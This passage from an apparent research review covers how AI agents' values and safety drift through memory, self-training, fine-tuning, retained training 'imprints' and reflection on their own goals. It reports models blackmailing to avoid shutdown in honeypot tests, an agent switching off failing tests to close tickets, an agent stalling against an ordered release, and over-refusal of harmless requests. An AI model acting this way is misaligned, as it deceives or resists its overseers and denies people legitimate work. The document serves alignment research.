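So the content of the memories was responsible. Zhao and colleagues read cases where a safe response had become unsafe, and concluded that the agents had mostly learned from the memories how to complete tasks, and rarely when to stop. Retrieving more memories made this worse. Harmful behaviour rose early and stayed above its starting level, and safety kept declining in longer runs of over 800 steps. When the memory also contained refusals of harmful tasks, the agents did less harm but started refusing harmless requests too.

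Some of the increase was a gain in capability. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output. The agent had previously failed at the harmful task because it got the format wrong, so those failures were little evidence of good values. In web tasks, the share was 17% or less.

An earlier study, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), found a larger effect in a coding agent. After the agent had completed three rounds of summarising strategies from its own software work, its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of attacks that succeeded rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so in many cases the agent neither refused nor produced working harmful code.

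Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory showed that some shortcut had earned good ratings in the past. One medical agent, whose memory showed good ratings for reassuring people, told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models took the shortcut against the user's or the company's interests in more than 60% of cases. The researchers designed these memories to expose the problem, so the figure doesn't measure how often real memories would lead agents to do this.

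Agents that retrained their own weights became less safe too. Shao and colleagues found that every model they tested scored worse on safety after training on data it had generated, and safety trended downward in the two models they followed through 200 steps. A computer-using agent that had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites stopped doing both. These results make it hard to assume that training a model on its own attempts is safe in general.

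### Emergent misalignment: a small lesson with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). A single round of training on about 6,000 examples is enough to cause the change, so it is too abrupt to count as drift. It still matters for forecasting drift, because it means the size and subject of an update are poor predictors of its effects.

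Rates vary a great deal. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight models on 13 datasets that can cause the effect. They measured each of eight kinds of bad behaviour as

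Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so that a model that moves from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, having gone half of the way to the worst possible rate. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. The two newest models were the least affected. That may be good news about newer models, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method may simply have had less purchase on Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points of capability, which could account for some of its score.

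A single misalignment rate can miss other changes in a model's behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's original eight questions, but the same models moved 0.18 towards discriminatory answers.

Besides insecure code, the known triggers include wrong advice in many fields, learning to cheat on harmless tasks, and even innocent-looking examples, such as unusual aesthetic preferences. The effect seems to depend partly on what the data implies about the speaker, since most of the broad effect disappears when the same insecure code is presented as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests that a little narrow training can have such broad effects because it mostly amplifies a kind of bad character the model acquired in pretraining. The paper identifies a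 small set of directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to this character and are present before any fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during training on bad data cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, and adding them to the original model produced rates of up to 45.4%. The tests used one model with 14 billion weights.

If so, the starting model should contain clues about what a bad update would do to it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that the model's internal activity on the test questions alone, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

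In deployment, bad examples would usually be mixed with a much larger amount of ordinary work. Dubiński and colleagues found that such mixing can hide misalignment without removing it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good examples also passed the standard questions but misbehaved when the prompt resembled code, as most prompts to a coding assistant do.

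### Whether a good character lasts

If a small update can bring out a bad character learned in pretraining, training might also be able to strengthen a good one. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They used honeypots, which are fictional scenarios that give a model the chance to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their starting model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved 22% of the time.

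Training the model on examples of an AI declining very similar bait reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient dataset contained no bait. It showed an AI giving careful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, and 3 million tokens (fragments of text) of it worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the examples with reasoning. This result depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's written statement of Claude's values, the rate was 19%.

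The advice dataset also improved the model's results on a broader audit. Training directly on honeypots could bring the honeypot score close to zero while helping much less elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

There is also some evidence that character training survives later updates. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's values and stories of AIs behaving well. After reinforcement learning, these models kept their advantage over a baseline trained without the documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could adopt different values after identical fine-tuning, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. Developers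 might therefore be able to influence what a model learns from experiences they don't choose.

However, the reinforcement learning in the first of these experiments used environments meant to make the model less harmful, so it pushed in the same direction as the character training. A job that rewards closing tickets might push the other way, and a model could be robust to training that reinforces its character but not to training that works against it. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

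Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many datasets to find a few that generalised well. Most of their direct attempts fit Lindsey's description. A developer can't tell whether its training generalises well by running tests that resemble that training.

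### From tendencies to motivation

Nearly all of these experiments measure propensities, and some of the measurements are only distantly related to how a model acts. Elcock and colleagues tested power-seeking and the wish to survive by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the two possible answers to a question. A model that picks "I would rather not be shut down" a little more often after a mathematics course may have come to value its survival, or it may have changed how it handles two-option questions. The internal measurements make the second explanation less likely, but they show how sharply a network separates two kinds of text rather than what it is trying to achieve.

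An agent's propensities can also shift while the aims behind them stay much the same. The agents with memories did more harm because they had many instructions for getting tasks done, and this doesn't imply that they wanted anything new. A change of motivation becomes a better explanation if an agent behaves worse across many unrelated tasks and continues to do so when its notes and prompts change. Emergent misalignment is therefore stronger evidence of changed motivation than a lower refusal rate is.

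A model can also change internally while its scores stay steady. When sycophancy moved partway back to its original level during fine-tuning, the models' internal activity kept moving away from where it had started, so they had reached a different state that gave similar answers. If the payroll assistant's scores in June match its scores in January, its behaviour on those tests hasn't drifted, but the reasons for that behaviour may have changed.

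## Imprints: traces of past training that behaviour does not show

Two copies of the payroll assistant could get the same scores in June and still respond differently to the same work in July. To state this exactly, let T(M) be the results of checkpoint M on a set of tests, and let U(M) be the checkpoint that M becomes after an update U. Checkpoints M₁ and M₂ carry different imprints if

T(M₁) ≈ T(M₂), but T(U(M₁)) ≠ T(U(M₂)).

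This depends on the tests and on the update. More tests might reveal the difference straight away, and a different update might affect both checkpoints equally. The model with two weights fits the definition if the auditor tests only the input on which the two versions agreed.

Psychologists have studied something similar since 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus described "savings", the effect that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked for savings in speech recognition models that learned German and then switched abruptly to French. The models' German accuracy fell to 25.9%, about what they scored on scrambled audio. Their French accuracy reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for models that had learned only French. But when German training resumed, they reached 70% accuracy in German in 14.3% fewer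 steps than the French-only models. Models that had started with English had hardly any advantage, so the savings came from the earlier German training.

### Six copies of one model

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro looked for imprints in the refusal of harmful requests, which is closer to a disposition than to a skill like understanding German. They started with a version of OLMo-2, a language model with 1 billion weights, that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They then trained six copies of it, each on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text: ordinary web pages, web pages chosen by a different filter, writing about norms for AI, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational material. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts. Finally, they gave all six copies the same fine-tuning on 100,000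 examples, some of which taught them to refuse.

After fine-tuning, the copies were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and capability. They then had identical preference training (DPO) on 60,000 pairs of answers. This training didn't target refusal, but every copy refused less afterwards. Lu and colleagues call the loss refusal erosion:

E = R(before the update) − R(after the update)

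where R is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses. A model could end with a high refusal rate just because it started with one, and subtracting removes that head start. In fact the safety-text copy started slightly behind, refusing 88.2% of requests against 89.5% for the web-text copy. The table shows how many points of refusal each lost, averaged over three test sets and three runs.

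| Update | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Preference training on votes by human users | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, arithmetic puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| Preference training, second model family (Pythia) | 25.3 | 10.5 |

The safety-text copy reached 58.7% accuracy in the divisor task and the web-text copy reached 59.4%, so learning less doesn't explain why the safety-text copy kept its refusals. The Pythia result is weaker evidence because its two copies already differed by almost five points before preference training.

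The text each copy had been trained on affected how well its refusal behaviour survived, in ways that would have been hard to predict from a description of the data. Mathematics and filtered web pages did not protect refusal. Writing about norms had mixed effects, although it contained more refusal phrases than the safety text did. Synthetic educational material protected refusal on some tests, and by the end the copy trained on it had a refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the copy trained on safety text.

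The order of training also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on both safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. The copy trained on safety text last lost 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on the three test sets, while the copy trained on it first lost 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7. So training on 500 million tokens of web text afterwards was enough to remove most of the protection.

The effect nearly vanishes when the final window is a tiny share of earlier training. On a slightly different set of prompts, the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal when it followed 49 billion tokens. After 504 billion it preserved 3.0 points, though runs varied too much to rule out zero, and after 4 trillion it preserved about 0.5. Shrinking the window to 5 million tokens at the original starting point also left almost no effect, so the relative size of the window seems to matter more than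 the age of the model. This is reassuring about large models, because any one later batch of text is a tiny share of their total training.

A more sensitive test might also have found the difference before preference training. Lu and colleagues generated answers by always taking the model's most probable next token, so a refusal that was barely more probable than compliance counted the same as a nearly certain one. If the safety-text copy favoured refusal by a wider margin, measuring probabilities would have revealed its imprint even though counting refusals did not.

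### Why a disposition can return faster

A much smaller amount of training can leave an imprint on a single disposition. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) studied what happens when a developer trains a disposition into a model, trains it away and then trains it in again. They define the alignment score S as the probability that the model's answer to a random prompt belongs to a chosen set of "aligned" answers. The set can be any kind of answer a judge can recognise, such as safe replies or favourable film reviews.

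In the simplest case, the answer is a single token and training on one answer doesn't directly affect the scores behind the others. One small step of fine-tuning then changes the alignment score by

ΔS = η S(1 − S) [ Σ pᵢ(gᵢ − hᵢ) − S Σ gᵢ² + (1 − S) Σ hᵢ² ]

where η is the learning rate and pᵢ is the share of answer *i* in the training data. Among the model's aligned answers, gᵢ is the share that are answer *i*, and hᵢ is the same for its non-aligned answers.

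The first sum in the brackets is the driving force. It raises the score when the training data look more like the model's aligned answers than its non-aligned ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force, which depends only on how the model answers now. The rebound force generally lowers the score of a mostly aligned model and raises the score of a mostly misaligned one. It is stronger when the model has few ways of answering. For example, Σ gᵢ² is 1 for a model with one stock refusal and 0.1 for a model that uses ten refusals equally often.

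Suppose two copies of a model each refuse half of all requests, and each has two possible refusals and two equally common ways of complying. One copy uses both refusals equally often. The other was once trained heavily on the sentence "I can't help with that" and still uses it for 90% of its refusals. If both copies are now trained on that sentence, the quantity in brackets is 0.5 for the first copy and 0.74 for the second, so the second copy's refusal rate initially rises 48% faster. Before this training, an auditor who only counts refusals will find no difference between the copies, though one who reads them may notice the repeated wording.

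Huang and colleagues call this faster return the rehearsal priming effect. Extending the formula to full-length answers requires assuming that training on one example affects the model's answer to another in roughly the same way throughout fine-tuning. Earlier work supports this assumption for short fine-tuning runs, but it doesn't hold for pretraining, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the theory works at industrial scale. They also can't measure the two forces directly in a large language model, so they test only whether the model's behaviour follows the predicted pattern.

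The experiments used base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and 8,192 examples per stage. In the safety version, the models trained on safe replies to harmful prompts, then on unsafe replies until their rate of safe answers was within half a percentage point of its starting value, and then on safe replies again. The first stage lasted between 128 and 1,024 steps, and the longer it lasted, the faster the models became safe again in the third. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern with favourable and unfavourable film reviews. They also saw it with emergent misalignment, where a few steps of bad data brought back broad misbehaviour that benign training had removed.

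They also looked for the imprint at the point where the scores matched. In one run, the smallest model gave the tokens of the original safe replies an average probability (geometric mean) of 25% before any safety training. After safety training and reversal, the average was 32% if the safety training had lasted 128 steps and 35% if it had lasted 1,024. Some of the rise from 25% might come from the reversal stage, which used the same prompts, so the increase with longer safety training is better evidence of an imprint. In the misalignment runs, the probabilities also stayed above their original level but didn't rise steadily with longer training.

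The rebound force implies that narrow safety training should be easier to undo. Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of refusals, ranging from one fixed sentence to replies in ten writing styles. All the models started from the same safety rate, but those with narrower training lost their safety faster, even when they were then trained on general instructions unrelated to safety.

Simple differences between training datasets can distort the results of experiments like these. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples appeared to realign the model and protect it against later misalignment, which would be the opposite of rehearsal priming. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could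 misalign the realigned model again.

Answer length alone can't explain the rehearsal priming results, because models with long and short first stages trained on the same kind of data in the third stage. Still, part of what the models relearned faster may have been a style of answering. The misalignment results are the least certain, because those runs used only 44 test prompts and matched the scores only to within three points.

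### A hidden goal, a readiness to learn, or geometry

An imprint might be a hidden goal that the model still has but doesn't act on in tests. It might be a readiness to acquire a disposition that the model currently lacks. Or it might only be a fact about the geometry of the weights (how far a training step in some direction moves the model's answers), unrelated to the model's goals.

Most of the results give little support to the idea of a hidden goal. If the safety text had given the model a lasting concern about harm, we might expect to see it outside refusals, but Lu and colleagues found no consistent difference between the copies in persona, values or sycophancy. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the copies' outputs were. Similarly, a model that quickly relearns to write favourable film reviews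 doesn't seem to have secretly wanted to write them.

Emergent misalignment is a better candidate for a hidden goal, because the bad behaviour that returns spans many subjects. In Dubiński and colleagues' models, a prompt that resembled code could still bring out the old disposition without any further training. We can't tell from this whether the models in the rehearsal priming experiments were in the same state.

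Describing an imprint as a readiness to learn fits the rehearsal priming and speech recognition results well, because in both the models relearned something they had learned before. It fits the refusal results less well, because neither the preference training nor the arithmetic tasks taught the safety-text copy to refuse again. That copy lost its refusals more slowly, so its imprint looks more like resistance to change than a readiness to learn.

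*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) provides the best evidence for the geometric reading. Pairs of identical small models played a simple text game. One model in each pair received rewards that depended on its answers, and its twin received the same rewards whatever it answered. Both then learned a new task. The models whose rewards had depended on their answers improved more than their twins in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.02 points. For two of the four targets, they started behind their twins and overtook them.

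Schulz then built a simplified mathematical copy of each model from its starting answers and its Jacobian, a table of how much each answer changes when each weight changes slightly. Before training on the new task began, these copies predicted advantages of 3.08 to 5.39 points for the four targets, and the real advantages were 3.27 to 5.39. When Schulz gave both twins the same Jacobian but kept their own starting answers, the predicted advantage almost disappeared. The imprint therefore lay in how training moved the answers, which can be explained without supposing that either twin had a goal the other lacked. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and the tasks were button games.

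The geometric reading is compatible with the other two, because a hidden goal would also have to be stored in the weights. So far nobody has shown that the geometry is related to a model's goals, which is what matters here. Lu and colleagues found that preference training moved the weights of both copies by almost the same amount, and that a known internal direction for refusal didn't clearly separate the two. They could not identify a mechanism.

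A model's internal activity can still contain information about its later dispositions that its answers don't reveal. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) used earlier checkpoints to predict the moral questions on which a finished model would give in to pressure from a user. Using the base model's internal activity as well as its behaviour reduced the prediction error by 7% for a model with 7 billion weights, and by 17% to 18% for models with 32 billion.

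### How long imprints last

Imprints can deteriorate as training continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a model on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after about step 100. The model recovered French immediately if training on French resumed before this deterioration, but relearned it much more slowly if training resumed later.

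In experiments with an artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues found that the time needed to suppress a behaviour was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the time needed to lose the representation behind it was proportional to 1/η². Suppression is faster because its steps go in the same direction, whereas the representation wears away through random movements that partly cancel out. With a learning rate ten times smaller, suppression takes ten times as many steps, but erasure takes a hundred times as many. Small updates could therefore leave an unwanted behaviour recoverable long after it stops appearing in tests. Pulling the weights back towards their original values also helped to preserve the old representations, so a penalty that limits drift may preserve imprints too, whether good or bad.

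Other internal differences last longer. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small image networks on two groups of digits in opposite orders, then gave both the same 50,000 updates. Their accuracies ended at 98.5% and 98.3%, but the difference between their internal representations had not shrunk. Mutlu didn't test whether the networks would respond differently to a further update, so this difference may not be an imprint in the sense used here.

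### What an experiment on goals would need

Lu et al. and Huang et al. measured propensities, not goals. *Alignment Pretraining* comes closer to studying goals by varying what models read about AI, but the lasting effect it found was visible in alignment tests and so wasn't an imprint.

In a direct experiment, researchers could train two copies of one model to ask questions for different reasons, one to find out what the programmer meant and the other to avoid a bad score. They would then train both copies on the same ordinary work until they matched on a wide range of tests. The tests should include cases where the two aims would lead to different actions, and should compare the probabilities of answers as well as the answers themselves. Researchers would also train control copies on text with similar vocabulary and style but no consistent aim.

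All the copies would next receive the same update, such as a month of bug fixes that either aim could have produced. Afterwards, the researchers would test them in unfamiliar jobs with unfamiliar tools:

- If a copy pursued its old aim by means it had never practised, that would be evidence of a hidden goal.
- If the old aim returned only after relevant examples, and faster than in the controls, that would suggest a readiness to learn it.
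- If the copies merely learned at different speeds, including on subjects unrelated to either aim, geometry would be a sufficient explanation.

The researchers would need to repeat this with many random seeds and several updates, since an imprint might show up after one update but not another.

### Why the training record is evidence

When two checkpoints get the same results on a set of tests, an auditor can't use those results to predict which will change more after the next update, but can sometimes predict it from a record of their training. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report a model's scores together with what it was last trained on. The record needs to include order and amounts, because two copies of a model would have the same list of datasets even if one trained on safety text first and the other trained on it last.

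A training record is only evidence of the imprints a model carries, as the surprising effect of the educational text shows. Schulz's forecasts suggest that auditors may also learn to read some imprints from the weights. A firm can also try an update on a spare copy of the model before applying it, but it has to decide which update to try, and the record can help with that. Suppose the payroll assistant learned in March to close tickets by switching off failing tests, and the firm trained the habit away in April. Tests in June may find no sign of the habit, but the record gives the firm a reason to check whether a small reward for closing tickets would bring it back.

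## Memory and reflection: how an agent may revise its goals, and how the changes spread

A saved memory can change an agent's goals, as an imprint in the weights can, though a memory is often plain text and so easier to read. Suppose the payroll firm's assistant, while fixing a rounding error, concludes that the programmers' requests matter only because employees need to receive the right pay. If the assistant has a memory, it can save this conclusion and read it at the start of every later session, including sessions on subjects that would never have prompted the thought. Otherwise, the conclusion is lost when the session ends. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* therefore predicts that reflection will matter far more in agents with memory than in those without.

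Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether memories can preserve a change after someone reverses its original cause. The agent's self-description, a text loaded into every session, told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that called for short, decisive answers, then put the agent through conversations with users who rewarded speed and confidence. The agent chose which conversations to store. Finally, Tallam restored the old description but kept the memories.

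A second model scored the agent's answers to five difficult workplace tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment, for how strongly they showed the decisive style. The average was 2.0 with the original description and no memories, 7.0 with the new description and the memories, and 5.4 after the old description returned. The share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

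or about two-thirds. But the memories recorded users who liked quick answers, and an agent that follows its users' preferences might have moved in that direction even if nobody had touched its self-description. Tallam had no condition that tests this. In a follow-up with two other models, the memories were 50 unrelated technical questions and answers. After the old description returned, the models' answers were still 78% to 80% as far in meaning from the originals, on average, as they had been under the new one. Here Tallam cautions that any extra text in the prompt might shift the answers this much.

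The experiments show that a firm can't assume that deleting a bad instruction will restore the agent's old behaviour while the memories remain. Neither experiment shows that the agent had a new goal.

In Tallam's experiments, a person made the first change, but an agent might also make it on its own. The argument for expecting this is that an agent planning a long job has to question its subgoals, and some situations will lead it to question its highest goals as well. When it does, it will tend to replace many specific values with a few general ones, and an agent with a memory will store the result.

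### Questioning the means and questioning the ends

Long tasks require an agent to abandon plans that aren't working. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) calls this "stepping back" and describes an agent's plan as a stack, with broad goals at the top and immediate steps at the bottom. The payroll assistant's stack might run from helping the firm, to correcting the payslips, to repairing the rounding function, to rewriting a particular test.

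They also propose that the agent step back whenever planning again from some level of the stack, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. Stepping back sooner wastes time working out the same plan again, and waiting longer wastes time on a plan the agent would reject if it checked.

The rule also applies to the agent's highest-level goals. If the agent would give up one of these goals after thinking about it, following the rule perfectly would lead it to think about the goal and give it up. Lucassen and colleagues call an AI's alignment reflectively stable if the AI would keep it when given the chance to modify itself. Alignment that lacks this property could last for a long time in an agent that rarely reflects on its goals, then fail as the agent gets better at planning.

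In one test of whether models behave anything like this, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 began solving quadratic equations by factoring, a method that was meant to fail, and were interrupted at intervals to be asked whether a different approach would be better. GPT-4 became more likely to recommend a change shortly before it switched to the quadratic formula. GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern. These are old models, and changing how to solve an equation is very different from reconsidering whether to help the user at all.

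An agent can also plan very well without questioning its goals. It usually has a reason not to question them, because an agent that sets out to fetch coffee won't fetch it if it decides to want something else. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, accepts this point in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025). He adds that training on long tasks penalises a model for leaving the task to pursue other goals.

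Herd replies that an agent can't pursue a goal well if it doesn't know what the goal is, and training leaves a model's highest goals vague. He imagines an agent that has finished sorting product reviews. It asks why it was sorting them and remembers that it was evaluating a product, then asks why again and remembers that a user requested it. It will usually stop there and deliver the result, but Herd doubts that it always will, because the same reasoning that clarifies a user's request could lead it to ask why it follows requests. He also expects the training penalty for changing goals to be only just strong enough, since it has no further effect once the model stops changing goals during training.

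This reply is more convincing about interpreting goals than about abandoning them. Asking what a programmer meant by "fix the payslips" is part of the job, and an agent can do it without asking why it works for programmers. But interpretation alone can change a great deal. One of Herd's examples is an agent that decides harmlessness requires it to force people to be safe. It would still believe it was pursuing the goal its developers gave it.

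### What might lead an agent to its highest goals

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests four situations that could lead an agent to reflect on its highest goals. One is a conflict between values, such as when a programmer asks an agent trained to be helpful, honest and harmless to tell a customer that an outage was shorter than it was. The agent might resolve the conflict by ranking honesty above helpfulness from then on, or it might just decline this one request. People often go with whichever value feels stronger at the time and never form a general rule.

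*Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue between alignment researchers, is partly about whether an agent could go on having conflicting goals. One side holds that a highly capable AI might work towards different goals in different contexts, with no single goal behind them. The other holds that such goals are unstable when the agent reflects on them. If the first side is right, an agent might never need to resolve the conflicts between its goals.

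New situations may also prompt an agent to revise its goals. When people have no settled preferences on a question, the agent has to work out what they would want. Developers may train for this by having models practise philosophy on hypothetical cases.

A change in the agent's concepts could also change its values, as sometimes happens to philosophers. Derek Parfit came to believe that personal identity involves nothing beyond psychological continuity. He concluded that no sharp line separates a person's future self from other people, and therefore that it makes no sense to care a great deal about how one's own life will go but not at all about how other lives go.

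An AI that valued conscious welfare might similarly come to think that consciousness doesn't exist. It could then decide that nothing matters, or transfer its concern to something more basic in its picture of the world. But it could also keep valuing what it valued before, as people who believe that consciousness is an illusion often do, so the change in belief doesn't by itself determine what the AI will value.

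Finally, developers may invite an agent to reflect on its values. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reach a reflective equilibrium in which it endorses its core values, and asks to hear about any disagreement. The term comes from the philosopher John Rawls. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes reflective equilibrium as the end of a process in which someone repeatedly revises both their principles and their judgments about cases until the two agree. For example, someone who believes that lying is always wrong, but also approves of a lie that saves a life, has to give up one or the other. Because the principles are open to revision too, a developer who sincerely invites this process can't fix the outcome in advance.

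Developers can also ask for a narrower kind of reflection, in which a model considers whether its answer fits a set of principles but takes the principles as given. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about how to follow whatever principles they receive with a request. On principles that were not in the training data, the trained versions of five models won between 82.5% and 94.7% of comparisons with models that had only received the principles in their instructions. A model can therefore get better at reflecting without being encouraged to revise its goals, although it might also apply this skill to goals that its developers wanted it to leave alone.

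### From many values to a few

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* suggests that an agent that reflects on its highest goals may come to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

Ngo's main example is utilitarianism. People who become utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, such as keeping promises, being fair and not hurting people. They notice that most of these promote welfare, and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. Keeping promises then becomes a means to that end. This gives them clear answers in cases where their old values conflicted or gave no guidance, but they also have to accept conclusions they would once have rejected.

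Systematization involves a tradeoff between simplicity, which favours replacing many values with one, and conservatism, in Ngo's sense, which favours preserving the agent's existing values and goals. Utilitarians give simplicity much more weight than most people do. Systematization isn't necessarily bad, and it can be milder, as when someone's concern for the people around them extends to strangers.

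It is hard to predict which broad value an agent will adopt, because several can cover the same narrow ones. The payroll assistant warns about risky edits, reports failing tests and follows instructions. It could come to see all three as ways of doing what the programmers would want if they thought about it carefully, or as ways of making sure that employees are paid correctly. Both values lead to the same behaviour in an ordinary week, but they could lead to different behaviour if a programmer weighed the risks and ordered a release despite a failing test. An assistant with the first value would give a warning and then release the software, while one with the second might stall, because it would now follow instructions only as a means of getting employees paid correctly. Ngo gives more worrying examples, such as an AI that starts out valuing emotional connections with people and appearing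 trustworthy, and systematizes these into gaining influence over people.

An auditor would find this change difficult to detect. Ngo points out that an AI's internal representation of good behaviour might hardly change when that behaviour goes from being an end to being a means. A check of whether the assistant reports failing tests would give the same result before and after the change.

But Ngo also gives several reasons to expect less systematization in AIs than in people. Even people mainly systematize their moral values, and rarely feel any urge to unify their tastes in food. AIs also have less need for simple values, because artificial networks face no tighter limits on size or data than human brains do. Ngo calls the opposite process value concretization. If a model values acquiring resources in general, and its developer then trains it where money is the only resource, the model may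 end up valuing just money. Similarly, months of continual learning on payslips alone might narrow the assistant's concerns to payslips instead of broadening them into a theory of welfare.

Lucassen and colleagues tested a simple form of goal revision, in which a model removes inconsistencies from its own preferences. They asked models to choose between cards from the game Dominion, two at a time, and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone with such preferences could pay a little for each swap and end up with the original card. When GPT-4 was shown a cycle in its own preferences and asked whether to remove it, it chose to remove it every time, under all six wordings of the question. GPT-3.5 had more cycles and did not always remove them.

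This suggests that more capable models are more likely to correct an inconsistency once someone points it out. The result is weak evidence about values, because a Dominion card is only useful for winning the game. In Ngo's terms, preferences between cards are strategies, and a good player would correct a bad strategy without questioning the aim of winning. Removing a cycle also requires much less change than adopting a broader value, because reversing one preference can be enough.

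### What agents have written when they reflect

As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiments that directly addressed how reasoning about goals affects a model's goals. In one long session, he asked Claude Opus 4.1 leading questions about what its goals really were. The model produced many of the arguments for goal change, but needed a lot of prodding to go into depth. With little prompting, it also expressed an interest in preventing shifts in its own alignment. This result is slight evidence for stability, though a single guided conversation can't show what a model would conclude by itself.

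*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, with 25 agents in a simulated desert where they needed water to survive. All ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and their characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each agent had a fixed profile listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, along with an editable copy. Each agent scored its new memories for importance, and when the total reached a threshold, the agent compared the two profiles and decided whether to revise the copy.

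Over nine runs of up to 300 steps, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27 of them, concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In a second study, with shorter runs of 40 steps, Ng and colleagues varied how much an agent had to remember before it could reflect:

| Threshold for reflection | Agents that revised their profile (of 25) | Average step of first revision |
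|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 |

Agents with more chances to reflect revised their profiles more often, but only 8 of 75 did so at all. At each of the two lower thresholds, the ruthless characters gained a net two boundaries that protected others. These changes don't suggest that the agents' goals were becoming more dangerous. The model's post-training may have influenced the ruthless characters, in which case reflection moved the agents back towards the character their developer intended. Ng and colleagues can't confirm this because they had no agents without assigned characters for comparison. Showing an agent its old and new profiles side by side may also have suggested that it ought to have changed. Many agents died of thirst before they had a chance to reflect.

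The experiment also measured only what the agents wrote. Ng and colleagues say that an edit to a profile doesn't show that the model has acquired a lasting value or that its actions have changed. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) gives a reason for this caution. It compared models' stated principles with those implied by their choices, and found that even small changes of context could substantially alter the preferences they expressed. A statement of values in a memory file is good evidence of motivation only if the agent's behaviour depends on it.

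### Whether a good character survives reflection

An agent that examines its highest goals may still decide to keep them, as most people do. A kind ten-year-old rarely becomes a cruel adult, however much they reflect while growing up. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes it as plausible that reflection will never dramatically override good motivations if developers instil them deeply enough.

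Herd is less hopeful, arguing that people stay kind partly because their brains have mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working while they reason. Language models lack these mechanisms, so he thinks they are freer to reason their way to a new interpretation of their goals. An agent might understand kindness well and still conclude that kindness was never its real goal.

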